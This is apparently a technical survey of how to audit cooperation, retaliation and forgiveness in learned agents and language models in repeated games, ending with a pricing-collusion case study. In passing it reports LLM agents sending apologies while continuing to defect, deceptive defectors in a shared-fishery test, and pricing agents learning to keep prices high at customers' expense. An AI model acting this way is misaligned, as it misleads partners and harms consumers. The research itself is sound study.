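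*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) measured how often each of 25 newer models cooperated after its opponent had cooperated and after its opponent had defected, which gives something close to a two-point curve for each model. The opponents included scripted strategies and, for some models, other language models. For four of the results, the last two columns below show what a partner would earn per round in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, assuming that the rates stay constant.

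| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.78 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2.51 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.06 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.43 | 1.89 |

Against the first two models, a partner scores higher by always cooperating than by always defecting, while the reverse is true against the others. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated.

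These rates are weaker evidence than a controlled sweep. Affonso pooled rounds from several games and many opponents, some of which were reacting to the model's earlier moves. The newest models also played only one trial of each game against each scripted opponent. Overall cooperation differed greatly between successive versions from the same company. It fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, so an auditor would have to repeat the test for each new version.

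The curve may also depend on whether the players expect to meet again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with a fixed partner and 28.5% when the experimenters shuffled partners between rounds. Most of the models showed no such drop. Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions, and Phi cooperated more often with shuffled partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%).

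### Steady partners in a collective-risk game

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test with scripted partners. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group's total reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, a catastrophe wipes out all savings with probability p. An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round.

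Each of five language models played alongside five identical scripted partners. The partners always gave 0, always gave 2, always gave 4, or copied the group's average. Each model played ten games with each type of partner at each of five risk levels, for a total of 1,000 games.

To maximise its payoff, the model should give nothing if its partners give nothing, because it cannot reach 120 alone. It should also give nothing if they always give 4, because they reach the target without its help. If they always give 2, they supply 100, and the model's 20 decides whether the group reaches the target. Contributing is then worthwhile when p is above one half, because the model keeps its other 20 for certain instead of risking all 40.

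The table gives the average total each model contributed. The last two columns show how much of that total it contributed once the outcome could no longer change.

| Model | Partners give 0 | Partners give 2 | Partners give 4 | Paid too late, partners give 0 | Paid too late, partners give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
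| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

The first three models have hump-shaped curves, as did some of the Zurich students. In an ordinary public goods game, giving less to generous partners would be free riding that costs them money. Here, a payoff-maximiser would give less, and this does the partners no harm once they have secured the target themselves. Whether a hump-shaped curve is a fault or a good response depends on the game, so the auditor needs to compute the best response for each game.

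Qwen3-235B contributed most when its partners contributed nothing. Its expected payoff was then 4.9, compared with 20 if it had also contributed nothing. This loss was not exploitation, because the group still missed the target and the partners gained nothing from its contributions.

Only 186 of the 1,000 games were exactly optimal, and in all of them the model contributed 20, its usual share. For every model except Grok 4.20, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions across the three fixed-amount partners. Risk explained very little of the variation, even including effects that depended on the partner, whereas it would have explained half for a payoff-maximiser.

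Some of the overpayment may have been reasonable. Huynh and colleagues did not tell the models that their partners followed scripts, so an early contribution could be a reasonable way to test whether the others would join in. Contributions made after the outcome was certain are harder to justify, although the prompt did not display the running total and a model could have miscounted. The prompt also did not state the player's goal. In separate games with no risk, where all six players were copies of one model, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 18.0 under neutral wording and 0.3 when the prompt added that only its own cash payoff mattered. Adding that sentence to the scripted-partner games might have changed the curves considerably, but Huynh and colleagues did not test this.

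They also checked whether a model's answers about the game predict how it plays. In separate calls, they asked which would earn more on average: paying 20 and reaching the target, or paying nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly all 90 times, switching its answer as the risk changed. Yet when playing, it contributed 20.2 units at 10% risk and 21.4 at 90%. A strongly risk-averse player could behave this way, but the gap is a reason to measure a language model's curve through play instead of having it fill in a table, as people do in the strategy method.

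Small differences in a partner's cooperation level can also matter more than the curve suggests. With partners that always gave 2, Qwen3-235B usually gave 18 instead of 20, and the group missed the target by 2 units in 47 of 50 games. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B tended to stop giving in the final round, when the others could no longer make up the difference. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 players did better with Qwen3-235B in the group because they usually gave more than the minimum.

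### Responding to a partner and responding well

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) separates a model's sensitivity to its partner from the quality of its response. Chu and Huang vary how reliable a partner's work is instead of how much the partner contributes. In each of 324 simulated collaborations, a model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check the result, help the partner or do the work itself. The rules specify every cost and probability, so Chu and Huang could calculate the decision with the lowest expected cost at each point.

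They also built 36 pairs of histories in which the model had taken the same earlier actions but the evidence about the partner, or the process behind it, differed. The best decision differed between the two histories in 31 pairs and was the same in the other five. Claude Sonnet 5 changed or kept its decision as expected in all 36 pairs, but both decisions were optimal in only 86.1% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol got both right in every pair.

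In one scenario, which involved choosing a contract, the cheapest choice was to keep the basic contract after the partner succeeded and switch to one that tied payment to performance after the partner failed. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the performance contract after a success and a still more protective one after a failure. Both bought too much protection each time, but would have passed a test that only checked whether their behaviour changed.

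Checking more often did not make a model a better judge of its partner. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a check in 29 of the 32 scenarios where the best first step was to buy none. In one case, six of the seven models bought a check that cost 0.30 and reduced later expected losses by only 0.046. Yet in 14 of 15 other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 chose a cheaper way of dividing the work when a slightly more expensive one would have revealed how good the partner was.

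That second failure matters for response curves because a policy can respond to a partner's cooperation level only if its own actions let it discover that level. If the curve is flat, the auditor should check whether the policy ever received this information before concluding that the policy ignored it.

### Levels the policy never met in training

The main weakness of this method is that a constant partner can push the audited policy far from the situations it normally reaches, where its action could depend on how the neural network happens to extrapolate. For example, ISAC's agents in Coopetition-Gym settled on contributions of around 35% to 45%, so a sweep from 0% to 100% would include many levels outside the range they normally encountered.

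A partner that gives the same amount every round can be as unfamiliar to a policy as the amount itself. A real partner that gives 50 on average will usually vary, and a policy may respond differently to it than to one that always gives 50. The threshold policy described earlier contributes 80 every round to a partner that always gives 50. If the partner alternates between 0 and 100, the policy contributes 80 only half the time, for an average of 40. An auditor can test several partners with the same average to see how much the curve depends on the script.

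Llama 2's response to a constant defector depended on how much of the game's history the prompt included. With the full history, the model defected at first, then began cooperating again, and after about round 50 it cooperated fully. With only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Fontana and colleagues suggested that the model was biased towards cooperation and had trouble using long prompts. They used the ten-round window for the rest of their experiments, partly because it produced the sensible response, so a developer who gives the model its full history could get a different curve from the published one.

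But deployment can also create unfamiliar situations. A partner may run out of money, break down or come from another developer. A hostile partner can look for a cooperation level at which the policy responds badly, and it profits just as much whether that response was learned or accidental. Some of the most important responses occur only off-path, in states that normal play never reaches. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that a policy can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect in such states. A partner considering cheating needs to know whether the threat is real, and the auditor can find out only by creating one of those states.

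The objection still limits what the auditor can infer. A bad response at 0% shows that the policy has a weakness there, but the expected loss depends on how often partners will give nothing. The auditor can record how much partners contributed late in training and mark the levels outside that range on the curve. The auditor can also compare policies trained from different seeds at those levels. If most respond the same way, the training method probably causes the response, and the next policy trained that way is likely to share it. If the responses vary widely, one frozen policy's result does not reliably predict the next one's, and the developer will have to test each policy separately or include partners who cooperate at those levels in training.

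## Varying when the partner stops cooperating

Two partners can cooperate equally often and still earn very different payoffs against the same policy. Tit for two tats, for example, cooperates unless its partner defected in both of the last two rounds. In a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner that defects for the first 50 rounds and then cooperates earns 205 against it. A partner that defects in every other round earns 400, although a response curve would plot both partners at 50% cooperation.

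A temporal deviation is a departure from cooperation defined by when it happens and how long it lasts. To test how a policy responds to one, the auditor runs a baseline in which a scripted partner cooperates throughout, then repeats the run with the partner defecting at chosen moments.

### The timed tests

| Test | What the partner does | Weakness the auditor is looking for |
|---|---|---|
| Single defection | Defects once, then cooperates again | Endless retaliation, or none |
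| Early defection | Defects in the opening rounds, then cooperates | No recovery from a bad start |
| Late defection | Cooperates until near the end, then defects | Exposure when little time is left to punish |
| Gradual decline | Contributes a little less each round | A response only to sudden changes |
| Alternation | Defects and cooperates in turn | A memory too short to register the pattern |

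A single defection by the partner tests a policy's forgiveness. Grim trigger never cooperates again, while tit-for-tat defects once and then cooperates again if its partner does. Economists test pricing algorithms with the same kind of deviation, a forced price cut. The auditor should repeat the test at several points in the game, because a learned policy may respond in round 10 but not in round 60.

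Early defection tests whether cooperation recovers, but the policy's own score can be misleading. If a partner defects for ten rounds against grim trigger and then cooperates for ninety, the partner finishes with 14 and grim trigger with 459. Grim trigger scores this high because the partner is scripted to keep cooperating with a defector. A real partner would probably stop cooperating, and each side would then earn 1 a round.

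The auditor has the partner start defecting near the end of the game, then repeats the test with earlier starts to find out how many final rounds a partner can exploit. Tit-for-tat can be exploited only in the last round, but against tit for two tats the partner still gains if it starts defecting three rounds from the end.

Gradually reducing the partner's cooperation can show whether the audited policy responds only to drops above a certain size. This test needs a game with degrees of cooperation. Suppose both players in a 100-round public goods game start by contributing 60 a round, and the policy stops contributing for good if its partner's contribution ever falls by more than 10 in one round. Compared with both players contributing 60 throughout, a partner that cuts straight to zero in the first round gains 12 in that round and loses 36 in each of the other 99. A partner that cuts by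 5 a round reaches zero in round 12 without triggering the response. It finishes the game 1,134 ahead of where it would have been under full cooperation, and the policy finishes 4,536 behind. Lowering the partner's contribution to the same level at several speeds would reveal the threshold.

A partner that alternates between cooperating and not cooperating tests whether a policy has a short memory. Researchers who study trust in computer networks call a similar tactic an on-off attack, in which a node behaves well to earn trust, misbehaves, and then behaves well again before the others exclude it. None of the five timing scripts that Pant and Yu used includes alternation.

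### Scoring the response

The auditor can describe the policy's response with three measurements and then add up the payoffs.

- Onset is the number of rounds between the partner's first defection and the first clear fall in the policy's cooperation.
- Depth is the largest fall below the baseline.
- Duration is the number of rounds from onset until the policy returns to the baseline and stays there.
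- Total payoff is what each side earns over the whole episode, compared with the baseline.

Suppose both players contribute 60 in the public goods game, and the audited policy contributes the average of its partner's last two contributions. The partner contributes nothing in round 10 and then returns to 60. The policy contributes 30 in rounds 11 and 12 and returns to 60 in round 13. Its response therefore has an onset of one round, a depth of 30 and a duration of two rounds. Compared with continued cooperation, the partner gains 12 in round 10 but loses 24 in each of the next two rounds, while the policy loses 48 in round 10 and recovers 6 in each of the next two. Both end up 36 worse off.

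Averaging over episodes can mislead in the same way as averaging over training seeds, so the auditor should score each episode separately first.

With language models, software errors can also look like responses to a partner. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected their own earlier results after finding that a limit on answer length had caused some models to return empty answers, which their software had silently replaced with fixed actions. In a timed test, such a replacement could look like the start of retaliation.

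An agent's messages also don't reliably show whether it has resumed cooperating. *From Apology to Action* (2026) studied apologies in prisoner's dilemmas played by four commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found that a model could keep defecting after sending a conciliatory message. An auditor who counted such an apology as a return to cooperation would underestimate how long the defection lasted.

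### Tit for two tats over 100 rounds

The table gives total payoffs for several timed tests of tit for two tats, with tit-for-tat for comparison. The figures for random defection are averages.

| Partner's behaviour | Partner, against tit for two tats | Tit for two tats | Partner, against tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Defects once, in round 50 | 302 | 297 | 299 | 299 |
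| Defects in the first ten rounds | 285 | 280 | 281 | 281 |
| Defects in the last two rounds | 304 | 294 | 300 | 295 |
| Always defects | 108 | 98 | 104 | 99 |
| Defects at random 30% of the time | 331 | 225 | 262 | 260 |
| Alternates, defecting first | 400 | 150 | 250 | 250 |

Constant defection is a less harsh test than it looks, because it earns the partner only 108 points. Tit for two tats cooperates for two rounds, giving the partner 10 points, and then defects for the remaining 98 rounds. Ten early defections also leave the partner worse off than steady cooperation. The best late switch is to defect in the last two rounds, which gains the partner only 4 points over steady cooperation.

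An alternating partner never defects twice in a row, so tit for two tats never retaliates. The partner alternately scores 5 and 3, totalling 400, while the policy scores 0 and 3, totalling 150. Random defection exploits the same weakness less efficiently, because the partner sometimes defects twice in a row by chance. A partner that defects at random 30% of the time scores about 3.30 a round, close to the most that any fixed random rate can achieve.

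Suppose the auditor reports only gains of at least 1%, which is 3 points here. The report would include the late switch but omit the single defection, which gains only 2 points. A reader would conclude that the policy had a slight end-game weakness and miss the exploit, which is to repeat the single defection. After one round of cooperation, the partner can defect again without retaliation from tit for two tats, so it can gain the 2 points fifty times.

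A better report would give both the gain from a single defection and the number of rounds before the partner can repeat it. Every two rounds, the partner gains 2 against tit for two tats but loses 1 against tit-for-tat.

Small gains are also hard to measure when play is random. If the partner's total varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 20, the auditor needs about 800 baseline and 800 test episodes for a gain of 2 to be twice its standard error. Repeating the defection within each episode makes the effect much larger and easier to detect.

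#### The strategy's tournament record

The biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit for two tats in Axelrod's second tournament, according to *Overview of past Tournaments*, part of the documentation for Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of strategies. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reprint the original ranking in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, and tit for two tats is not among the top 15 of the 63 entries. They also reran the tournament 25,000 times with the surviving code, and tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs.

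One rival entry, TESTER, was designed to test for this weakness. Axelrod-Python describes it as defecting on the first move and then, if its opponent never defects, alternating between cooperation and defection. If the opponent defects, TESTER cooperates as an apology and then plays tit-for-tat. TESTER finished 46th, so a strategy can exploit one policy heavily and still do poorly against the field.

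Tit for two tats did much better in a 2012 tournament with 19 strategies, placing third by average score according to Axelrod-Python. A tournament score depends on which opponents enter, so a policy with a serious weakness can rank highly if few opponents exploit it.

### The one-shot deviation principle

Over 100 rounds, a partner can choose from 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of moves, about 10³⁰, so the auditor cannot try them all. The one-shot deviation principle from game theory greatly reduces the number of checks. Against a frozen policy, a partner's strategy is optimal from every situation if and only if the partner could not gain in any situation by changing one move and then returning to the strategy.

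A situation includes everything that affects what happens next: the round number, the state of the game and the policy's memory. Tit for two tats depends only on whether its partner's current run of defections is zero, one, or at least two rounds long, so with 100 rounds there are at most 300 situations to check.

Single changes are enough because a series of changes to the partner's strategy can benefit the partner only if some single change does. If the last change in the series does not help in the situation where it occurs, the partner can drop it and do at least as well. The same reasoning then applies to the change before it, and so on. If no single change helped in any situation, the partner could therefore drop the whole series without losing anything.

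This reasoning needs a last change, so it works for any game with a fixed number of rounds. It also works for endless games if later payoffs count for less and less, so that gains in the distant future cannot make up for losses now. Without such discounting, the principle can fail. For example, if a partner received a prize only for making a sacrifice in every round forever, a single sacrifice would not benefit the partner, but sacrificing forever might.

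#### Why testing the normal path is weaker

The principle requires checks in every situation, including off-path ones. Suppose a policy plays tit-for-tat, except that after three defections in a row it cooperates for the rest of the game. Starting from steady cooperation, a single defection leaves the partner 1 point worse off overall, unless it comes in the last round. An auditor who tested only single departures from normal play would therefore report just the usual last-round weakness. But a partner that defects in every round earns 5, 1 and 1 in the first three rounds and 5 in each of the remaining 97, for a total of 492, while the policy gets 2.

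A single change would have revealed the problem if the auditor had tested it after two defections, when a third defection earns the partner 1 and returning to cooperation earns 0. Steady cooperation never reaches that situation, so the auditor would have to start a test from it.

An auditor can use the principle to check whether a strategy is optimal, but not to measure how far it falls short. Against tit for two tats, a partner that always cooperates could gain 2 by defecting once, so steady cooperation is not its best response. The best response is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, and to defect in round 100 as well. This earns the partner 402, which is 102 more than steady cooperation, and leaves the policy with 147.

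A profitable change in an off-path situation also does not prove that the partner can exploit the policy from the start of the game. If reaching that situation lowers the partner's payoff by 10 and the change raises it by only 3, a partner that starts from normal play has no reason to go there. The auditor should report the loss from getting there along with the gain.

#### Learned rules that pass only on the normal path

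*How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) compares the two kinds of check on learned rules, using pairs of agents trained in a simulated negotiation. The agents take turns making a modest or demanding proposal, which the other agent can support, stand aside from or veto. Vetoing a demanding proposal in normal play leads to a revision stage. Other vetoes start a punishment stage, which can end once a proposal passes.

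The researchers trained 1,000 pairs of agents for two million rounds at each of many settings, then gave each agent a fixed rule: take its most likely action at every decision point. They tested whether an agent could gain by changing one action while its partner's rule stayed the same, counting any gain above a billionth of a point. They ran this test once on only the decisions that arise in normal play under those rules, and once on every decision in every stage.

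When the chance of another round was 23 in 24, the agents agreed in 95.1% of the final training rounds. In that setting, 88.9% of the pairs passed the check on normal play, but only 0.3% passed the full check. Punishment had taken up 0.1% of those final rounds, so the agents had little recent experience of it. When the chance of another round was 5 in 6, punishment took up 3.4% of the rounds and 35.3% of the pairs passed the full check. Van Elteren and Kleshnina caution that the comparison does not isolate lack of experience as the cause of the lower pass rate.

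The result also depended on how training began. When the learners started with high estimates of their future rewards, about 86% of pairs still passed the check on normal play, but 38% to 39% now passed the full check. Extending 100 of the original runs to 200 million rounds raised the share passing the full check to 26%. These results come from simple learners with a small set of actions. A full check is impossible for most neural-network policies, whose memories can take too many states to list.

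The same study imposed disputes on the trained pairs, but with learning switched back on, so it shows how disputes change the agents' rules rather than how a frozen policy responds. Van Elteren and Kleshnina restarted each pair in the punishment stage, restarted a control copy in normal play, and let both learn for 2,000 more rounds. An agent cast at least one veto in 55.0% of first episodes after a dispute, compared with 23.6% in the controls. Punishment rules changed for 28.1% of agents in the disputed pairs and for fewer than 0.1% in the controls.

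Yet in both groups, a proposal passed with someone standing aside in 83.5% of the last 1,000 rounds. An auditor who recorded only this rate would conclude that the dispute had no lasting effect. To audit the frozen rules, researchers could restart the agents in the same stage with learning off and measure how long they took to return to normal play.

### Forgiveness in language models

Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (ICML 2026), and found marked differences in how the models forgave and exploited partners in repeated games. Their forecasts of a model's behaviour in new scenarios, based on five to ten others, explained about half of the variation on average (R² = 0.51), so a short set of tests is a weak substitute for measuring forgiveness directly.

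In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model for its next move after every possible outcome of the previous round, including outcomes that might never arise in ordinary play. They asked each question 50 times. In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated 41 times out of 50, and the other models below always cooperated. The last column applies the models' measured rates to a partner that defects once and then always cooperates.

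| Model | Cooperates after the partner exploits it | Cooperates after exploiting the partner | Cooperates after both defect | Average length of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 round |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% | 42% | 50 rounds |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | Permanent |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 98% | 56% | 0.8 rounds |

Claude Sonnet 4 retaliates once and then forgives, which looks ideal by this measure. But it also cooperates after both players defect, so it would cooperate with a constant defector every other round. Over 100 rounds, that partner would alternate between earning 5 points and 1, for a total of 300, the same as from steady mutual cooperation. The model would earn only 50. A hostile partner could therefore lower the model's score by 250 points without lowering its own, and the single-defection test would not reveal this.

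These calculations assume that the model sees only the previous round, as in the prompts that Pal and colleagues used. When they showed the models two rounds, they described Llama 3.3 70B as willing to cooperate unless its partner had exploited it twice in a row, which is close to tit for two tats. In the same passage, they also list Llama among the models that always defected after being exploited, so its behaviour is unclear. Testing it against a partner that alternates between cooperating and defecting would show which description is correct.

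Many models appear to respond quickly when a partner's behaviour changes. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, switched the partner's strategy during repeated prisoner's dilemmas and found that models responded within a few rounds. But a fast response is not necessarily a good one. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 would both retaliate in the round after a defection, but only Claude would then stop retaliating.

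Communication can change how long retaliation lasts. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), agents with a neutral persona returned to cooperation after mutual defection with probability 0.09 when they could not exchange messages and 0.22 when they could. If these probabilities stayed constant, the average wait would fall from about 11 rounds to between four and five. An auditor should therefore test a policy with the communication channels it will have in use.

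### Known and hidden last rounds

A late-defection test measures different things depending on whether the policy knows when the game ends. If both players know which round is last, each does best to defect in it. If each expects the other to do so, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. If the players do not know when the game will end, continued cooperation can be rational.

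For his second tournament, Axelrod stopped telling entrants how long matches would last. Knight and colleagues explain that he drew five match lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds. A program could not plan to defect in the last round, so its success in that tournament does not show how it would handle a known deadline.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun's prisoner's dilemma always lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts did not tell the models so. The models cooperated in about 89% to 95% of valid responses up to the last round. Pechon-Elkins and Chun originally compared this with the prediction for a known ending, which is defection throughout. Their corrected version no longer treats the cooperation as a failure to apply backward induction, because the models did not know which round would be the last.

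Pal and colleagues compared the two conditions directly in 15 pairings, matching each of five models with itself and with every other model. When the prompt described a game of at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When it specified exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected, in the last round of every game it played and never earlier. The other four models would have scored higher by defecting in the last round too, whatever their partner did.

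*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more, by 1.8 to 3.3 tokens, when the prompt gave a probability of continuing than when it gave a fixed number of rounds. But its cooperation did not drop in the last round. Smaller models behaved the same way under both descriptions. An auditor needs to compare the two descriptions and check the last few rounds separately, because a model can respond to how the ending is described without responding to the ending itself.

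Affonso recorded cooperation round by round in ten-round games whose length the models knew. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost every time in round one and 56.9% of the time in round ten. Gemini 3 Pro started at 86.9%, stayed above 54% through round nine and fell to zero in round ten. GPT-5 Nano stayed below 2.7% throughout. He puts the typical last-round rate for people at 10% to 20%.

These averages don't show what caused a decline. Some of the models' opponents had already defected by round ten, so part of Claude's decline could be retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden drop to zero is much harder to explain that way. An auditor could separate retaliation from end-game effects by having the partner cooperate in every round and comparing games with a known ending to games with a hidden one. Any decline that appears only when the ending is known would be an end-game effect.

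A policy that cooperates in the last round loses payoff if its partner defects in that round. A policy that always defects in the last round avoids this loss, but it exploits any partner that cooperates to the end, and a partner that expects this has a reason to defect earlier.

### One uncooperative agent in a shared fishery

When a group shares a resource, the timing of a defection also affects how much is left for everyone. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Subtle Art of Defection* with four language-model agents that talk and then take fish, or another shared resource, for up to 12 rounds. If they take too much, the resource collapses. In the test runs, one of the four agents was uncooperative.

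The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write round-by-round plans for six kinds of uncooperative behaviour and revise them as the game went on. In one greedy plan, the agent takes 25 units a round from the start until nothing is left. In a punishment plan, the agent cooperates until another agent takes more than 8 units, then takes 40 in every later round. The table gives the average number of rounds the resource lasted, and the uncooperative figures are averaged over all six behaviours.

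| Model | All four cooperative | One uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Kulshreshtha and colleagues summarise the result as perfect stability among cooperative agents and rapid collapse with an uncooperative one. However, only the two GPT models were perfectly stable without a defector. Groups of Mistral 7B agents exhausted the resource after one round even when all agents were cooperative, so the test cannot show how that model responds to a defector.

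Agents that were greedy or rushed to take resources before others caused the fastest collapses. Deceptive agents caused slower ones, and agents following the punishment plan did the least damage because they waited for another agent to take too much. This is consistent with early defection doing more harm, but the behaviours also differed in how much the agent took and what it told the others. To isolate timing, the auditor would have to keep the amounts and messages the same and change only the round in which the agent began to overfish.

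The results also do not show whether the uncooperative agent gained. With GPT-4.1-mini, the average catch per agent fell from 120 units to 47.7, but this average combines the defector with its three partners. A catch of 145 units, the target of the greedy plan, would mean the defector had gained by exploiting its partners, while a catch below 120 would mean it had harmed both them and itself. Separate totals for the defector and its partners would distinguish the two cases.

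## Do pricing agents punish undercutting? An audit worked through

The best-known timed test of learned policies comes from economics. Researchers train two pricing algorithms together, force one to undercut the other for a single period, and record how both respond. Usually the other algorithm cuts its price too, both prices climb back within a few periods, and the deviator ends up worse off than if it had never cut. This pattern looks like punishment and became the main evidence that pricing algorithms can learn to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) reproduced the result on more than a thousand frozen pairs, but also found that a deviator planning further ahead would gain against most of the policies.

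### The pricing game

Two firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same time, period after period. Each unit costs 1 to make. Buyers favour the cheaper product, but they do not all switch to it, and some buy neither. If firm i charges pᵢ and the other firm charges pⱼ, firm i sells

qᵢ = exp(4(2 − pᵢ)) / [exp(4(2 − pᵢ)) + exp(4(2 − pⱼ)) + 1]

and earns (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ.

If each firm maximises its current profit given the other's price, both charge about 1.473, the competitive or Nash price, and each earns 0.223 a period. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.925 and earn 0.338 on each product. If both firms charge 1.925, either can cut its price to about 1.66 and earn 0.41 for one period, while the other's profit falls to 0.20. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma with many degrees of cooperation, in which charging a high price is the cooperative move.

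Here the firms cooperate at their customers' expense. A policy that made every undercut unprofitable would be hard to exploit, which is good for its owner, but it would also help keep prices high, which a competition authority wants to prevent.

The collusion index measures how far prices have risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473).

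Some studies use profits instead of prices in this formula, which changes the result. When both firms charge 1.775, for example, the price index is 0.67 and the profit index is 0.87.

### Learning from a table

The agents use Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. Each can charge one of 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. It remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible states. For each state and each price it could charge next, the agent estimates its profit from then on, with each period counting for 5% less than the one before. It stores these estimates in a table of 225 rows and 15 columns.

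After each period, the agent updates the one estimate it has just tested:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this period + 0.95 × best estimate in the new state).

At first the agent sets its prices at random. The probability of a random price then shrinks towards zero, and the agent increasingly charges the price with the highest estimate. Once learning is off, the policy is a list of 225 responses, one for each state, which an auditor can read in full.

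### The forced price cut

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) trained 1,000 pairs of pricing agents until neither agent's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods. The profit index averaged 0.85. They then forced one agent to charge, for one period, the price that would earn it the most against the other's current price. After that, both agents followed their learned policies.

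The most common long-run price was 1.78. When one agent cut its price from there, the other lowered its own by about 13%, to 1.54, whether the cut was large or small. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The deviator lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. In the online appendix, Calvano and colleagues (2020) report that a cut to the most profitable price was unprofitable in about 94% of sessions. When they forced one agent to charge the competitive price for five periods in a row, prices followed a similar path afterwards.

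Calvano and colleagues had several reasons to call this punishment. Agents without memory, which cannot respond to a price cut, priced close to the competitive level. Agents that gave little weight to future profit did too: when each period's profit counted only 35% as much as the previous period's, the profit index fell to 0.16. Across different learning settings, harsher responses were correlated with higher profits (correlation 0.76).

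They also pointed out that after small forced cuts, both agents lowered their prices further, below the level of the cut, before returning, and argued that a system simply drifting back to its resting point would not overshoot in this way. This argument assumes a smooth return, but a lookup table can send prices from any state to any other, so it can overshoot without a rule whose purpose is to punish.

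### Forcing the price up instead

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of pricing agents for two million periods each, then switched learning off. The average price index was 0.67. When they forced one agent to undercut, the other lowered its price in 1,013 pairs. Prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006 pairs, after 4.7 periods on average. The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92%. The agent that undercut gained 0.035 in the period of the cut and lost 0.208 afterwards, in discounted terms. Its net loss of 0.173 is about 3% of what it would have earned if both firms had kept charging 1.775, close to the original figure.

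They then repeated the test but forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period, which gave the other agent more customers. In 960 pairs the other agent still cut its price, from about 1.78 to about 1.51, and both prices then recovered as before. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso credit Epivent and Lambin (2024) with discovering that price rises set off the same price wars as price cuts.

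This weakens the case for punishment but doesn't settle it. In game theory, a rule that enforces an agreed price may respond to any departure from it, including a price rise that benefits the rival. Epivent and Lambin accept that such a rule can be part of an equilibrium, but they know of no human cartel that has used one. The average price drop was also slightly smaller after a rise (about 0.27) than after a cut (about 0.30), and Calvano and colleagues also found milder responses to upward deviations.

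### Why prices come back

With learning off and no randomness, the two prices in one period determine the two prices in the next. Only 225 price pairs exist, so play must eventually settle on one pair or repeat a cycle of pairs. That final pair or cycle is called an attractor, and the price pairs that lead to it form its basin.

In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a single attractor whose basin contained all 225 states, so prices return to that attractor after a cut, a rise or any other disturbance. To find out how much of this came from training, the researchers applied the same forced cut to 1,024 pairs of tables filled with random values.

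| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which prices returned | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average periods to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Average number of attractors | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Average share of states in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |

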